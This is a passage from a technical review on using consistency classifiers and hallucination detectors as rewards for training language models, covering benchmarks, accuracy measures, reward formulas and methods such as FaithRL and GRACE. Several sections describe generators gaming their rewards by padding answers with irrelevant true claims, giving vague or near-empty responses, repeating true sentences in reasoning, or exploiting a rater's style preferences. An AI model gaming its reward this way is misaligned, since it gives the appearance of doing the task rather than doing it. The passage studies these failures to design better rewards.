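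A text-to-text model can do the same job by writing a single token. The third MiniCheck model, which builds on Google's Flan-T5, receives a document and a claim and learns to write "1" if the document supports the claim and "0" if it does not. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of "1" is the consistency score. The loss is again cross-entropy, but over the whole vocabulary instead of two or three labels.

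These results on LLM-AggreFact's first version show how little size alone achieves. The costs cover all 13,000 or so test pairs, at 2024 prices.

| Model | Form | Weights | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-DBTA | encoder | 355 million | 72.6% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | text-to-text | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| T5-NLI-Mixed | text-to-text | 11 billion | 61.0% | $7.39 |
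| GPT-4 | prompted language model | not public | 75.3% | $107 |

T5-NLI-Mixed is about 14 times as large as MiniCheck-FT5 and was trained on nearly 50 times as many pairs, but its pairs came from general NLI datasets.

A reasoning model writes an assessment before it gives its verdict. It can work through a claim in stages, and a person can read the assessment to see what it marked as wrong. *FaithLens* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter detector that explains its verdicts in this way. Reasoning models are slower, because writing an assessment takes hundreds of steps instead of one, and their output is usually a word rather than a probability. Running the model several times and counting the verdicts gives a finer score but multiplies the computation.

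It isn't clear that written reasoning makes small detectors more accurate. In the Hallucination Self-Play experiments, the detector that answered directly started almost nine F1 points higher on RAGTruth than the one that reasoned first. Yu and colleagues tested two versions of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, on the same dataset. The version that reasons at length scored 66.1, and the ordinary version scored 65.4.

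### Training a detector by reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a reasoning model usually requires examples of good assessments, but most datasets contain only labels. Labels are enough for reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own assessments and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. For HARPO, Yu and colleagues used this approach to train their detector, HA-GRM, from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

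The reward depends on both the verdict and the unsupported spans the model marks. An answer in the wrong format gets 0, and a correctly formatted answer with the wrong verdict gets 1. If the verdict is right, the answer gets 1 plus an F1 score between 0 and 1 for the overlap between its spans and the human annotators' spans. A correct verdict with none of the right spans therefore gets no more than a wrong verdict, which discourages lucky guesses.

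The researchers trained the detector on RAGTruth's summarization and question-answering tasks but left out its third task, describing businesses from structured data. The table gives F1 for each task, and its last column gives the share of all hallucinated responses that the detector caught.

| Detector | Summaries | Questions | Data-to-text | Overall F1 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
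| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 65.76 | 54.67 | 85.41 | 74.58 | 80.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.10 | 70.48 | 65.09 | 66.37 | 56.2% |
| HA-GRM | 69.47 | 67.75 | 83.94 | 78.08 | 71.6% |

HA-GRM had the best overall score, but the untrained model scored higher on data-to-text, the task missing from the training data. Supervised fine-tuning did best on questions but lost 20 points on data-to-text, so most of what the model learned did not transfer to that task. Reinforcement learning lost only 1.5 points there. This may be because it strengthens assessments the model could already write, and so changes the model less.

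HA-GRM's overall gain came from raising fewer false alarms, but it caught fewer hallucinated responses than the untrained model, which is a serious drawback in a reward model.

### Scoring every token

A detector can also score each token of an output separately. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained such detectors, called TokenHD, on solutions to mathematical problems. They are meant to detect errors in reasoning rather than disagreement with a source, but the training method could be used for either.

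Four language models marked the errors in each solution, and the researchers averaged their marks, giving more weight to the more reliable models. Most tokens are correct, so a detector could achieve a low loss by labeling every token as correct. To prevent this, the researchers weighted the cross-entropy loss. If 5% of tokens are wrong, wrong tokens get a weight of 0.95 and correct tokens get 0.05.

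The smallest detector, with 0.6 billion weights, reached a token-level F1 of 63.6 on incorrect solutions from the MATH-500 test. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than 50 times as large, reached 55.1. However, the small detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels, so these scores measure agreement with those models.

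The detectors' scores also depended on which model wrote the text. The training solutions came from GPT-4o-mini, and the 8-billion-weight detector scored 64.6 on new solutions from that model but only 41.4 on solutions from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A generator's style also changes during reinforcement learning, so a detector that is accurate on the generator's early outputs may be less accurate on later ones.

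### Long sources

Small classifiers can process only a few hundred words at a time, and NLI premises are mostly single sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits both the source and the summary into sentences and scores every pairing. It keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, since one supporting passage is enough, and averages these scores over the summary. In one of the paper's examples, an NLI model gave a three-sentence summary as a whole an entailment probability of 0.91, although its third sentence scored at most 0.04 against any source sentence.

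Suppose a generator summarises the Harwick news item in two sentences, and a classifier scores them against the item's three sentences as follows:

| Source sentence | "Cyclists can still use the bridge." | "Cyclists must walk across." |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the vote and the closure) | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 (pedestrians and cyclists) | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 3 (the repairs) | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Highest score | 0.95 | 0.20 |

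With a threshold of 0.5, the mean of the two highest scores (0.575) passes and the minimum (0.20) fails. The minimum gives the right result here, because the claim that cyclists must walk isn't in the item.

Laban and colleagues found, however, that the mean worked better on real summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1% against 68.8% for the minimum. The minimum rejects a whole summary if the classifier wrongly rejects one sentence. If a classifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and its errors are independent, the minimum will reject 40% of faithful ten-sentence outputs. The mean can easily hide an error in a long output, because nine sentences that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.05 have a mean of 0.86.

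Taking the highest score also becomes riskier as the source grows. If an unsupported sentence has a 1% chance of wrongly passing against any one chunk, it has a 39% chance of passing against at least one of 50 chunks, again assuming independent errors. If each chunk is a single sentence, no chunk of the news item supports "The bridge will be closed to cars from March until autumn", which combines the first and third sentences. Larger chunks help with both problems, and the MiniCheck models use chunks of a few hundred words.

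Laban and colleagues also trained a small layer that uses all the scores for a summary sentence, not just the highest. This raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%. The benefit of splitting texts into sentences depends on the classifier. One trained only on MultiNLI improved from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. One also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, scored 72.1% either way.

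Splitting each output sentence further, into single facts, seems to matter less for accuracy. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, it raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4, while checking took two to four times as much computation. Splitting can still help locate an error.

Large language models may not use a long source well, even when all of it fits in their context. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave four models a question, a context and two answers, and asked which answer was better. The models mostly did well when the context was under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens they all scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Some failures were responses in the wrong format, which partly explains the scores below chance.

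To create reliable training examples, the researchers first found the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the answers from those alone. They then put the remaining text back around the passages and kept the verdict. A second stage trained the models to prefer verdicts that matched their own explanations. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 25.2% to 87.0%. Its average over all lengths rose from 38.4% to 62.1%, which is still not far above chance. The model's score on a standard test with short contexts fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. Automatic measures such as ROUGE determined which answer counted as better, so the results are only indirect evidence about consistency.

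### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 summaries, of which 900 are consistent with their sources and 100 are not:

| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 consistent summaries | 855 | 45 |
| 100 inconsistent summaries | 30 | 70 |

The classifier's plain accuracy is 92.5%, only 2.5 percentage points higher than accepting every summary would give. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its 95% accuracy on consistent summaries and 70% on inconsistent ones, is 82.5%, compared with 50% for accepting every summary.

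Precision and recall describe how well the classifier finds one of the groups, usually the inconsistent one. Recall is the share of inconsistent summaries that it rejects, here 70%. Precision is the share of its 115 rejections that are right, here 61%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 65%. Precision and F1 depend on how common inconsistent summaries are. If the same classifier checked 500 consistent and 500 inconsistent summaries, its precision would be 93%.

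All these figures also depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier accepts a summary. Raising it catches more inconsistent summaries but also rejects more consistent ones. A threshold of 0.5 suits some models better than others. In the *MiniCheck* comparison, choosing a separate threshold for each dataset raised the trained version of SummaC from 62.1% to 71.3%, but MiniCheck-FT5 only from 74.7% to 75.1%.

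ROC AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold because it measures only how often a consistent text scores above an inconsistent one. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of consistent texts accepted against the share of inconsistent texts accepted at every possible threshold. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), for example, a detector called Jev had an AUC of 0.976 on a conversational version of RAGTruth, but an F1 of only 0.522 at a threshold of 0.5. There were only 12 positive cases, so a few false alarms could sharply reduce its precision.

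A classifier is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that roughly 80% of the texts it scores at about 0.8 are consistent. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group texts by score and find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of texts that are consistent. They average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Just Ask Jev* reports errors of 0.066 to 0.116 on LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits, a set of edited summaries, which means the average gap was about 7 to 12 percentage points. A classifier that is well calibrated on one dataset may be badly calibrated on another where errors are rarer.

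### Current results on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact is the most widely used benchmark for these classifiers. Its human-labelled claims come mostly from language models. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, first. Bespoke Labs reports a score of 77.4% for the model in *Bespoke MiniCheck*. The leaderboard includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024, so it doesn't show how today's strongest models would do.

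More recent work suggests that small specialised detectors remained competitive at least through 2025. *FaithLens* reports the best results in a comparison that included o3 and GPT-5.2, at less than a hundredth of GPT-5.2's cost. It used a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact because an earlier review of that benchmark and another dataset had found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. So many labels are doubtful that a lead of a point or two on the original benchmark means little.

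Averages also hide large differences between the component datasets. In the original comparison of 18 systems, the best balanced accuracy was 88.8% on REVEAL, which contains steps of reasoning about Wikipedia passages, but 60.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. The score on the dataset most like the intended task is a better guide than the average.

### Which measurements matter for a reward

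The most important figure for a reward model is its false acceptance rate, the share of inconsistent outputs that it accepts. A classifier can have a high F1 and still accept many inconsistent outputs. HA-GRM had the best F1 in its comparison but accepted 28% of the hallucinated responses in RAGTruth, whereas the untrained Qwen3-4B accepted 19%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, accepted only 1.3%, but more than half of its alarms were false. False alarms are also harmful, because the generator loses rewards for good outputs. If they mostly affect paraphrases, for example, training will favour copying.

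False acceptances are most harmful on hard prompts, where most of the generator's outputs are inconsistent. Suppose a classifier accepts 5% of inconsistent outputs and 95% of consistent ones. If 10% of the outputs for a prompt are inconsistent, fewer than 1% of the accepted outputs will be inconsistent. If 90% are inconsistent, that share rises to about a third.

Ranking matters too, but only among outputs for the same prompt, because methods such as GRPO compare each output with others for that prompt. An ordinary ROC AUC also compares outputs from different prompts, so it can be high even when the classifier can't rank outputs for the same prompt. For example, a test set might contain ten summaries of an easy article, nine of them consistent, and ten of a hard article, one of them consistent. A classifier that gives every summary of the easy article 0.9 and every summary of the hard article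 0.2 has an AUC of 0.90. But because it scores all summaries of the same article equally, GRPO would have no reward differences to learn from.

Laban and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which choosing among summaries by their NLI scores sometimes increased the number of errors. That study proposed testing classifiers on consistent and inconsistent summaries of the same document. Laban and colleagues did not use this test in their benchmark because several of its datasets lacked such pairs. A team that plans to use a classifier as a reward can create such pairs by sampling several outputs per prompt from its own generator and having people label them.

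The classifier's speed and cost limit how many outputs the generator can learn from. On one graphics processor, Laban and colleagues measured about 6,200 documents a minute for an NLI model that reads each document whole, 433 for the trained version of SummaC, and 23 for QuestEval, which generates and answers questions about the text. If each training step produces 512 outputs, scoring them would take about 5 seconds, 71 seconds and 23 minutes respectively. A run that produces 300,000 four-sentence summaries needs 1.2 million sentence checks. At the prices per check in the *MiniCheck* experiments, these would cost nearly $10,000 with GPT-4 and about $22 with MiniCheck-FT5.

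## Turning the classifier's output into a reward

A consistency classifier outputs several probabilities for each pair of texts, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each generated text or each part of it. The formula that converts these probabilities into that number determines which mistakes the generator learns to avoid.

### Four formulas

Suppose a generator writes three summaries of the Harwick news item:

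- Supported: "The Mill Street bridge will close to cars from 1 March."
- Unsupported: "The Mill Street bridge will close to cars from 1 March after a routine inspection."
- Contradicted: "The Mill Street bridge will close to cyclists from 1 March."

The table gives invented classifier probabilities for each summary and the reward each formula computes from them. It includes two yes-or-no rewards, one that requires entailment and one that only forbids contradiction.

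| | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of entailment | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of neutral | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Probability of contradiction | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| **Reward:** log-probability of entailment | −0.03 | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| **Reward:** entailment minus contradiction | 0.96 | 0.28 | −0.80 |
| **Reward:** one minus contradiction | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
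| **Reward:** 1 if entailment is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward:** 1 if contradiction is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Methods such as GRPO compare outputs for the same prompt, so the differences between rewards matter more than their absolute values. Under one minus contradiction, the routine inspection lowers the reward by only 0.01, so training barely discourages the generator from inventing such details. Under the formulas that require entailment, the same detail lowers the reward a lot, and the easiest way to avoid this is to leave the detail out. But the generator will also learn to leave out true details that the classifier doesn't confidently label as entailed, such as a loose paraphrase or a conclusion that takes two steps to reach. Roit and colleagues used the log-probability of entailment as a reward, and in the version with the highest entailment scores,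 the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 words.

A reward that requires entailment is appropriate for summaries, because everything in a summary should come from the source. If the premise is a few retrieved web pages, the same requirement would penalize the generator for true statements that the pages don't support.

The log-probability and entailment minus contradiction rank the three summaries in the same order, but the log-probability ignores how the remaining probability is split between neutral and contradiction. A summary with an entailment probability of 0.05 gets −3.00 either way, whereas entailment minus contradiction gives 0.05 if the other 0.95 is neutral and −0.90 if it is contradiction. The log-probability also has no lower limit. Entailment probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 both indicate a bad summary, but their logarithms differ by 2.3, about twice the gap between the supported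 and unsupported summaries above. If most outputs for a prompt are bad, much of the training will go toward ranking the bad outputs against each other.

Some evidence from detection suggests that contradiction adds useful information. Laban and colleagues trained versions of their summary checker on different subsets of the three probabilities. Entailment alone worked well, and adding contradiction gave small improvements for the models trained on ANLI and MultiNLI. They measured detection accuracy, however, and did not train a generator.

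Researchers have mostly used one minus the contradiction probability for purposes other than training generators. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) uses it to estimate whether a generated answer is correct, with the generated answer as the premise and the known correct answer as the hypothesis. The paper then uses these estimates as labels for learning when a model should answer or abstain.

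Entailment minus contradiction is a weighted sum with weights of 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. *Self-Correcting RAG* uses such a sum with a strongly negative weight for contradiction to guide a search among possible answers. It takes each sentence's highest score against any passage and averages these scores over the answer, as the method of Laban and colleagues does.

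Keeping only the highest score across passages can cancel the penalty for contradiction. Suppose the weights for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 1, 0 and −5. A passage that contradicts the sentence, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, scores −4.48. An unrelated passage, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, scores −0.03. The formula keeps −0.03, so the sentence receives almost no penalty for the contradiction. A safer rule would take the highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability separately, then combine them, although with many passages this would also pick up more of the classifier's false alarms.

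### Scoring outputs, claims, sentences or tokens

We also have to choose the unit of text to which we apply the formula. Suppose the generator writes "Cars may not use the bridge from 1 March. Repairs will cost £2 million." The news item supports the first sentence but doesn't mention a cost. For simplicity, assume that each sentence contains one claim and a supported claim earns a reward of 1.

| Unit of scoring | Reward for the words about cars | Reward for the words about repairs |
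|---|---|---|
| Whole output, yes or no | 0 | 0 |
| Share of supported claims | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each sentence separately | 1 | 0 |
| Each token separately | 1 | 1 for "Repairs will cost", 0 for "£2 million" |

Giving one reward to a whole output makes it hard to work out which parts deserve it, a problem called credit assignment. If an output contains a correct sentence and an invented one, a low reward penalizes both. The generator can still learn to keep the correct sentence, because it will also appear in outputs without the invented one, but this takes many samples.

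Roit and colleagues scored whole summaries because their classifier was trained on complete texts, so its score for half a sentence would mean little. They used the log-probability of entailment as the consistency reward for the end-of-summary token and gave every other token zero. Scoring the whole output also catches errors that depend on several sentences together.

A claim-level reward requires a model to split the output into separate claims and check each one. The simplest way to combine the results is to take the share of claims that are correct, but this rewards padding. An answer with 8 correct claims out of 10 scores 0.8, and adding 10 obvious truths raises the score to 0.9 even though both errors remain.

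*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead counts the correct claims and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, right or wrong. If the penalty is 0.3, a correct claim adds 0.7 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 0.3. A claim with probability *p* of being correct therefore adds *p* − 0.3 on average, which raises the reward only if *p* is above 0.3. Without the penalty, wrong claims would not lower the reward, and the generator would gain by making as many claims as possible. Even with the penalty, padding an output with true claims would raise the reward, so the output also has to reach minimum scores for relevance, verifiability and faithfulness, and gets −1 if it misses any of them.

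*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical language model, deals with padding in two steps. It first groups claims that have nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group, so that repeating a true statement does not dilute an error. It then weights each remaining claim by how central it is to the response, so a wrong diagnosis should be penalized more than a mistake in a passing remark.

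Claim scores are usually combined into one reward for the whole output, so they don't solve the problem of credit assignment. A sentence score doesn't need combining, because the training program can assign it directly to that sentence's tokens. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether assigning rewards this way makes a difference. They trained models to answer factual questions and gave each sentence a small reward or penalty depending on how often its subject and object occur close together in Wikipedia. This is a much cruder check than an entailment classifier. In a sample of 700 sentences, those whose subject and object never occurred close together were correct 24% of the time, compared with 81% for those whose subject and object did so at least 20 times.

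The comparison is still useful because the researchers assigned the same scores in two ways. Without the sentence scores, a Llama model with 3 billion weights averaged 32.6% accuracy on five sets of questions. Accuracy rose to 35.5% when every token in a response received the response's average score, and to 37.7% when each token received its own sentence's score. So the scores helped even when averaged, but assigning them by sentence added 2.2 points of the 5.1-point gain. The researchers ran this comparison on only one model.

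Scoring each sentence takes many more checks than scoring whole responses. Fan and colleagues calculate that 100 training updates, with 3 questions per update, 16 responses per question and 5 sentences per response, require 24,000 checks. For two Qwen3 models, a full run with their method took just under two hours on average. A run with the method from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, which checks sentences with an entailment model, took ten hours.

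Detectors like those of Min and colleagues, which mark individual wrong tokens, could in principle provide token scores, but it isn't obvious that this precision would help a generator. In the example, the wrong tokens are "£2 million", but the generator's mistake was to start a sentence about the cost when it had no figure. After "Repairs will cost", almost any continuation would be invented. A sentence-level penalty also discourages those opening words, which is probably what a trainer would want.

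### One verdict on a whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* goes against the trend towards finer scoring by using a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which gives a whole response 1 or 0. The method is meant for general questions without a source document, so the researchers first had to find evidence.

They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept those whose existing answers contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched the web using the existing answer, saved up to ten pages, and discarded the prompt if they found fewer than three. They did this in advance so that web searches wouldn't slow down training. During training, a keyword-based search picked the eight saved passages, each up to 512 tokens long, that were most relevant to the generator's new response.

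A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the prompt, the response and the passages together and looks for contradictions. A clear contradiction makes the reward 0, but claims that the passages don't mention don't lower it, so the reward is in effect a yes-or-no version of one minus contradiction. "I don't know" also gets full reward. Because the checking model doesn't process each claim separately, training ran two to four times as fast as with a claim-based reward.

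The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with about 8 billion weights, and compared the result with two main alternatives. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses collected beforehand. The other was reinforcement learning with VeriScore, a continuous reward equal here to the percentage of correct claims. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect claims in long answers, or of incorrect answers to short questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of responses, and the last column averages its score with those from nine other tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming.

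| Qwen3-8B | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Continuous claim-based reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the binary reward was only about three points better than the continuous one. The two rewards differed more in their effect on the generator's AlpacaEval score, which fell from its starting value by 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with the continuous reward. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the binary reward had a larger advantage on long answers, with a hallucination rate of 37.7% against 46.9%, but the continuous reward lowered AlpacaEval by only about 8%.

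The generator trained with the binary reward mostly became more selective. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, it declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, its overall accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had not lost the ability to answer.

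A rule that punishes only contradictions gives full reward to an invented detail that is too obscure to appear in the saved pages. The generator doesn't seem to have relied on this loophole much. The hallucination rate in long answers still fell by more than a third under a stricter test, which counts a claim as correct only if retrieved evidence supports it.

### Does an all-or-nothing reward resist hacking?

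The researchers argue that the binary reward is harder to exploit because it gives no partial credit. Under a continuous reward, the generator can raise its score by adding irrelevant true statements or by replacing details with safe generalities. Their VeriScore-trained model did write vaguer text. Under a strict binary reward, an answer that contains any error scores 0, so padding it doesn't help.

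This argument covers padding, but a generator can also avoid contradictions by leaving things out. Saying very little is the easiest way to avoid every contradiction, and the binary reward does not discourage it. In one experiment with a weaker KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving away from the original model's behaviour, the generator produced very short, uninformative responses and its AlpacaEval score fell. A penalty three times as large prevented this, so some of the resistance to hacking came from the penalty rather than the form of the reward.

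The researchers also tried three intermediate designs:

- Giving 1 if more than half of the claims were correct, and 0 otherwise, still lowered the general quality of responses.
- Rewarding the percentage of claims that the evidence did not contradict led the generator to write true but less relevant statements.
- Having Qwen3-32B rate the whole response from 0 to 10 led the generator to exploit the rater's preference for certain styles.

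They conclude that the reward needs to be binary and to judge the response as a whole, but the experiments only partly support this. When claim-level scores are thresholded at one half, padding can still lift an answer with several errors above the threshold. They do not report a fairer test of claim-level scoring, which would give a reward of 1 only if every claim passed.

The continuous reward in this comparison was just the percentage of correct claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses both rewards as baselines, describes a VeriScore reward that also has terms for detail and relevance, to avoid problems such as overly short responses. The binary reward therefore beat a continuous reward that lacked the terms meant to prevent vagueness and irrelevance. The 22.8% drop in AlpacaEval shows what can happen when the reward is only a percentage, but it doesn't show how a well-designed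 continuous reward would perform.

However, adding a relevance term may not be enough. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduced several training methods, including FactGRPO, whose reward combines counts of supported and total claims with a relevance term. In practice, this term was so small that the reward still rose with the number of true claims that did not address the prompt. About two fifths of long responses contained such claims, and this was the case for every method that produced long answers. A relevance term has to be large enough to outweigh the reward the generator can gain by adding irrelevant claims.

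An all-or-nothing reward has another drawback on long outputs. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of passing the check, independently of the others. A response with 5 claims has a 59% chance of earning a reward of 1, but a response with 30 claims has only a 4% chance. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt. With 30 claims each, all eight would fail about 71% of the time, leaving no differences in reward to learn from. The generator would also get no credit for reducing its errors from ten to one.

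*Only Say What You Know* calls the binary signal "sparse but robust". *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* did not use the binary reward to select data for DPO, because too many prompts gave only zeros or only ones. Reinforcement learning still worked, probably because only responses that contradict the saved pages receive a zero, and because everyday prompts lead to fewer errors than requests for obscure biographies. A single yes-or-no verdict would probably be too coarse for reports of several pages. A trainer could apply it to each paragraph instead, but would then miss contradictions between paragraphs.

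### Scoring each sentence of the reasoning

A reward for the final answer alone leaves a reasoning model's intermediate steps unchecked. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights answered questions about news articles it was given. The articles supported 67% of its final answers, but only 6% of its reasoning texts had no unsupported sentences. Many of the unsupported sentences had little to do with the answer. When the researchers counted only those that the answer depended on most, the share of reasoning texts without any rose to 39%.

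The researchers also tested whether these errors do any harm when the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the model's false statements, and the model answered 59% of these questions unfaithfully. This figure overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors out of the five for each article. But it shows that a false step can reflect a misreading that affects the answer to another question.

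Their method is called FaithRL, a name it shares with the separate method by Gui and colleagues. It splits the reasoning into sentences and uses HHEM-2.1, a version of Vectara's detector, to check each one against the source. The reward then depends on the final answer:

- If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1.
- If the answer is right, the tokens in each supported reasoning sentence get 1 and those in each unsupported sentence get −1. The answer itself gets 1.

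An unsupported step therefore no longer earns any reward, even if it leads to a correct answer. HHEM-2.1's scores are imperfect, with a precision of 86% and a recall of 83% against human labels of the reasoning in 200 responses.

FaithRL also changes how the generator's outputs are sampled. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the reasoning just before it and has the generator continue from there. Training then compares two outputs with the same beginning, one with the unsupported sentence and one with the new continuation. If the new continuation gets a higher reward, the difference is attributed to the text after the cut, where the outputs differ. This also assigns credit to a step, but without a separate score for each sentence.

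#### True sentences that add nothing

With sentence rewards, the generator learned a new way to score well, which was to write true but redundant sentences that each earned 1. In one case, it had to decide whether the film *Wild City* or the film *Codine* had the director who was born earlier. It repeatedly stated who had directed each film and that this agreed with the information provided, but never compared the directors' birth dates.

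To counter this, the researchers use a model that measures similarity in meaning to compare each sentence with all the earlier ones. If the highest similarity is above 0.9 and the detector accepts the new sentence, the program subtracts 0.2 for each time the generator has repeated the earlier sentence, including this one. The first repetition earns 0.8, the next 0.6, and the fifth nothing. A separate penalty applies when the text reuses too many word sequences. During training, the redundancy check found repetition rates between 10% and 16%, with the highest for the DeepSeek model.

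The table shows the results of removing one component at a time from the DeepSeek version, averaged over five sets of questions. Faithfulness is the share of final answers that the source supports, and accuracy measures how closely the answer's wording matches the known correct answer.

| DeepSeek model, 1.5 billion weights | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2 | 44.9 |
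| Reward for correct answers only | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.2 | 54.3 |
| FaithRL without the word-repetition penalty | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| FaithRL without the redundancy penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |

Resampling mattered most. Removing it lowered faithfulness by 12.6 points, leaving the model barely more faithful than before training. The redundancy penalty, which directly targets the reward hacking, made a difference of only one or two points, and results varied by about a point between runs. The penalty may still be worthwhile, since these measures cover only the final answer and would not show how much padding the reasoning contained. None of the experiments removed the sentence scores while keeping the resampling, so the scores' contribution is unclear.

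#### Rewarding only the answer

FaithRL's most important result for reward design is that rewarding only correct answers, the ordinary method it was meant to replace, can make a model's reasoning less faithful. During training with that reward, the DeepSeek model's final answers to news questions became more faithful, but its reasoning became less so. The reward strengthened whatever reasoning came before a correct answer, including the false parts. With FaithRL, both improved. Among responses with correct answers, the share of reasoning sentences that the source did not support fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, according to Qwen3-32B, which had not supplied the training reward.

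For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, the answer-only reward lowered the average faithfulness of the final answers from 90.1% to 81.8%, while FaithRL raised it slightly, to 91.5%. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker than it looks, because training on correct answers lowered that model's accuracy from 44.9 to 38.7, although the reward was meant to raise it. This suggests that something else went wrong in that run, and part of FaithRL's lead may come from a poor baseline.

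*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) provides a second test with a simpler reward. The GRACE dataset contains reasoning texts in which people labelled 2,044 steps as faithful or unfaithful to the source. Of the texts with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Pham, Le and Luu also made a larger training set, mostly from examples on which three language models agreed, and used it to train a small Qwen3 model to label steps.

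They then used this model in reinforcement learning. The reward is the sum of three parts: a penalty of 1 for a badly formatted response, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer's words match the correct answer, and the share of reasoning steps that the small model labels faithful. If a response is well formatted, four of its five steps are labeled faithful, and its answer is exactly right, the reward is 1.8. Every token in the response gets the same reward, so unlike in FaithRL, the reward doesn't show which step was wrong.

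| Qwen3 generator | Reward | Answer score, documents | Answer score, logic | Faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | none | 17.7 | 50.7 | 67.7% |
| | answer only | 39.1 | 53.5 | 63.6% |
| | answer and steps | 40.1 | 56.0 | 74.6% |
| 4 billion weights | none | 49.1 | 69.5 | 77.3% |
| | answer only | 53.8 | 70.2 | 77.7% |
| | answer and steps | 55.2 | 72.3 | 78.7% |
| 8 billion weights | none | 53.2 | 69.7 | 78.3% |
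| | answer only | 60.2 | 73.5 | 76.1% |
| | answer and steps | 63.5 | 73.9 | 79.1% |

The answer-only reward made the reasoning less faithful in the smallest and largest models, but not in the middle one. This partly confirms the FaithRL result and suggests the harm is not inevitable. Adding the step score improved faithfulness in all three models, but the gain over the answer-only reward was 11 points for the smallest and only 1 to 3 points for the others.

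The faithfulness figures need some caution because they come from Qwen3.5-27B, which had also helped to label the data for the reward model. A second judge, from Google's Gemma family, gave similar results, but a Gemma model had helped with the labels too. The generators may therefore have learned partly to satisfy these judges. The answer scores also rose, and they don't have this problem because they depend only on known correct answers. On questions about documents, the largest model's answer score rose from 60.2 to 63.5 when the step score was added.

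Because the step score is a proportion, a response can raise it by adding trivial but faithful steps. A response with three faithful steps out of four scores 0.75, and adding five such steps raises this to 0.89. The reward in *GRACE* has no penalty for redundancy, so longer training could well lead to the kind of padding that appeared in FaithRL.

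## Training the generator with the reward

Once the reward formula is set, training repeats a cycle of sampling outputs, scoring them and adjusting the generator. Each batch comes from the latest version of the generator, so researchers call its outputs on-policy. If the generator picks up a new kind of mistake during training, the mistake appears in the next batch and receives a score, whereas a dataset collected beforehand would not include it.

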